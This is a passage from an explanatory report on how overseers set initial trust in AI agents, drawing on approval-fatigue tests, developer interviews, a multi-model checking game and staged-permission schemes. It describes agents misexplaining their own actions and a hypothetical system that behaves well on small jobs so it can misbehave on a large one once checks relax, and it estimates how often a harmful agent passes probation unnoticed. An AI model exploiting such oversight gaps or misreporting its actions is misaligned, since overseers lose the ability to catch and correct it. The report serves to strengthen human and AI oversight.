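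Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six people approved a dangerous command near the start. They may have trusted the agent, assumed that a paid test could do no real harm, or not understood what the command did. The test doesn't show which. It also came from a company arguing for a change to its own product, and a tester with nothing at stake may be less careful than an employee working on a live system. Even so, the result is a reason not to count an approval as evidence that someone judged the action safe.

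People did look harder at plans. According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Some of those users had probably just changed their minds, but the rejections show that users engaged with what they read. The interviewed developers also put effort into plans, and many then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did, which works only if the agent follows the plan. One developer estimated that agents explained their own actions incorrectly about 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when they were wrong.

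### Which human mechanisms carry over

The best evidence is for disposition. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how far they trust automation in general, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with a starting estimate of the assistant's accuracy about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale, or 8 points before adjusting for AI knowledge and how much people enjoy thinking. Two overseers at opposite ends of the trust scale would therefore start almost 30 points apart. Among people with the same estimate of the assistant's accuracy, each additional point of general trust was also associated with about one-third higher odds of letting it answer, which resembles a trusting stance.

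Two-thirds of those starting estimates came from the second and third tasks, when participants had already seen the assistant work on something else, so the figure is not a pure measure of initial trust. Like the studies of human disposition, it explains why people differ but not why the average is where it is. People who knew more about AI were slightly more optimistic, by about 2 points for each point on that scale, so training overseers in AI may not make them more sceptical.

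There is also evidence for categorization, mostly from cases where it lowers trust. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments by Richardson and colleagues (2024) in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. They also cite Manoli and colleagues (2025), who found that people became warier of AI systems in general after seeing one behave harmfully. Seeing one person behave the same way raised their wariness of humans less. People often generalize from one outsider to the whole group in a similar way. The similar starting estimates for grammar, travel and pictures also suggest that participants were judging "an AI" and not its ability at a particular job.

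Trust based on a role is a more speculative case. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* that emergency workers have to grant AI systems swift trust, and that it would break easily under stress. The paper proposes a framework and reports no measurements, so it is not evidence that emergency workers do trust AI this way.

The evidence on institutional cues is indirect. Several interviewed developers kept their agents' default settings, and one used an agent another team had chosen and installed. They may have assumed that someone competent had made the settings safe, which would be institution-based trust, or they may not have thought about it. Students in the OpenClaw study agreed that they would be comfortable only in a low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5) and that they would use the agent in future with the right safeguards (4.45), but these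 ratings show only what students said they would want. A proper test would offer the same agent with and without a guarantee and compare how much access people gave it.

Some developers also treated passing software tests as proof that an agent's code was correct, and quick glances at its work as a reliable way to spot problems. These checks resemble the small tests that create the illusion of control. A test the agent wrote itself, or a glance at a summary it produced, can reassure overseers without making them much more likely to find a hidden mistake.

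Obligation probably matters least in trusting a new AI system. In the trust games that Johnson and Mislin pooled, people reportedly sent less to simulated partners than to real ones. This fits the idea that people trust strangers partly to avoid insulting them, since a computer can't be insulted. But generosity would also explain the difference, because people have less reason to give money to a computer. Either way, the result doesn't show that people expect a machine to be less reliable. It also comes from experiments published by 2011, long before people could hold a conversation with a machine.

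If overseers feel no duty to trust an AI agent, they can ask for checks without an awkward conversation with it, but they may still feel awkward toward other people. For example, a consultant who limits a new agent's access could seem to be criticising the manager who bought it or the colleague who set it up. No experiment has yet measured how strong this social pressure is.

### When a new version replaces a familiar one

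Unlike a colleague, an AI system can change overnight. When a company updates the model behind an agent, the name, screen and settings usually stay the same, but the track record the overseer has seen is the old version's. Overseers may therefore trust the new version because of how the old one performed.

The scripted-assistant experiment offers some support for this idea, because participants seemed to carry beliefs from one task into the next. Those whose final estimate was ten points higher in one task started the next about three points higher. Some of that link only reflects that some people are more optimistic in every task. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the difference fell from 3 points to 0.4, although two starting estimates per person are very few for such a comparison.

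The order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% right started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right. So some of the effect of experience carries over to the next task, but most of it does not. The carryover between two versions doing the same job could well be larger, because the new version is likely to resemble the old one.

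Usage data are consistent with this but don't prove it. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which reproduces Anthropic's summary, reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code nearly doubled within three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model. If users had started from scratch with every release, the length would probably have dipped each time. But the longest stretches come from a small number of heavy users, and Anthropic measured how long the agent worked, not what users thought of it. A direct test would be to ask the same overseers to estimate the agent's reliability before and after an update they knew about.

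It is reasonable to carry over some trust from an old version of a system to a new one. Suppose the old version handled 95% of jobs well, and that four out of five updates leave this rate unchanged while the fifth lowers it to 60%. The best estimate for a new version is then 88%. An overseer who had allowed the old version to do work that requires a 90% success rate should withdraw that permission until the new version has shown that it meets the standard, but could let work that requires 80% continue.

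### When the overseer is an AI system

Firms increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, and these overseers also have to decide how much to trust a system before it has a track record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how much six AI models checked a partner's work when they had to pay to do so. In the game, four players each solve one puzzle, and the team escapes when a player submits all four answers correctly. A player can pay a coin to check someone else's puzzle. A player who submits a wrong answer is eliminated, and if nobody submits anything in a round, the game removes a player at random. Three players were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it made mistakes.

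Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game when the scripted partner was right.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Memory, partner always right | Memory, partner wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
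| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% once the partner had a reliable record. GPT-5.4 mini cut it much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. The four behaved roughly as the gradual models of trust predict people will, checking a lot at first and less as they had more good experiences. After a mistake in the first game, three of those four did not reduce their checking as much as they otherwise would have, although the mistake made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's total.

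The column without memory comes closest to measuring initial trust. GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at the scripted partner, or roughly one check every five games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3%, or roughly one every 12 or 13 games. The two Claude models checked the same partner about once a game. This large difference may reflect only the order in which the models worked, not their initial trust, because all of them began with the first two puzzles and the scripted partner always had the last one.

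After a partner made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on that partner, while the Claude models checked the whole team. The Claude models became warier of a partner after two mistakes in a row than after two mistakes several games apart.

Models that checked less generally scored better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst in every version of the game, and 99% of its eliminations came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. Chen therefore warns against requiring AI systems to check each other as much as possible. But much of the result comes from the game's rules, which penalize delay. An overseer guarding a client's database may lose little by waiting but a great deal by missing one bad command. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and each condition with memory had only five or ten runs.

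Checking a partner 60% to 85% less is efficient when the partner is honest, but it also gives an opening to a system that behaves well on small jobs in order to misbehave on a large one. By contrast, the classifier in Anthropic's test kept the same block rate however long the session lasted. A firm can therefore choose whether to let an AI overseer relax as a record builds up, which it cannot do with a tired employee.

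Using several agents also makes it harder to say who is trusting whom. V and colleagues describe a developer who approves one agent's software design, which a second agent then uses to write the code. The developer never rereads the design but still depends on it through the second agent's work. An overseer who checks only the last agent in such a chain gives unearned trust to all the others.

### Who the studies observed

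Very little of this evidence concerns people whose job is to oversee AI. The participants were online workers, students, paid testers, and developers supervising agents that they had chosen to use or that they used in their own work. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to find out how people oversee AI in practice.

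Assigned overseers could well behave differently from the developers and testers. Their employer pays them to check, and they may be blamed for a failure they missed, which should make them more careful than a tester. But they may also have to review far more actions, in fields they know less well, for a system somebody else selected. The developers deferred when they lacked knowledge, and the testers caught less as requests piled up, so these conditions could make assigned overseers less effective. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but researchers know least about the people who will provide it.

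### What staged permissions can and cannot correct

A firm that expands an agent's access in stages limits the damage from a wrong initial estimate of the agent's accuracy. If an overseer expects the agent to be right 75% of the time and it is right only 30% of the time, starting with read-only access to one client's files means the overseer will find out before its mistakes do much harm. Staged access also helps overseers who are too pessimistic, because it gives the agent a chance to show what it can do.

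Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting permissions by type of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, ask once before writing files, and never ask before searching a folder. This matches what the students wanted and could also reduce the number of requests, which matters if people catch fewer dangerous commands after their 50th request than after their fifth. No one has tested whether overseers would use the attention they saved on the important requests. But if the settings become too complicated, people may give up and choose something far too permissive or too strict.

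The main weakness of staged permissions is that they depend on the overseer noticing failures. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10% of its tasks. If the overseer notices every case, the agent has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tasks with a clean record. If the overseer notices 13.6% of them, as the testers did, that chance is about 50%, so the firm would widen a dangerous agent's access about half the time. Adding stages doesn't solve the problem if the same overseer misses the same failures at every stage.

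A clean record also loses some of its value whenever the agent gets new access or its model changes. The firm should therefore keep limits on what the agent can destroy, even after a long run of good work.

The firm can at least find out how reliable its records are by planting a few harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the real requests, as Anthropic's test did, and counting how many its overseers stop. If they stop half, an agent that misbehaves in 10% of its tasks has about an 8% chance of completing 50 tasks with a clean record. The firm can lengthen the probation until that chance is small enough.
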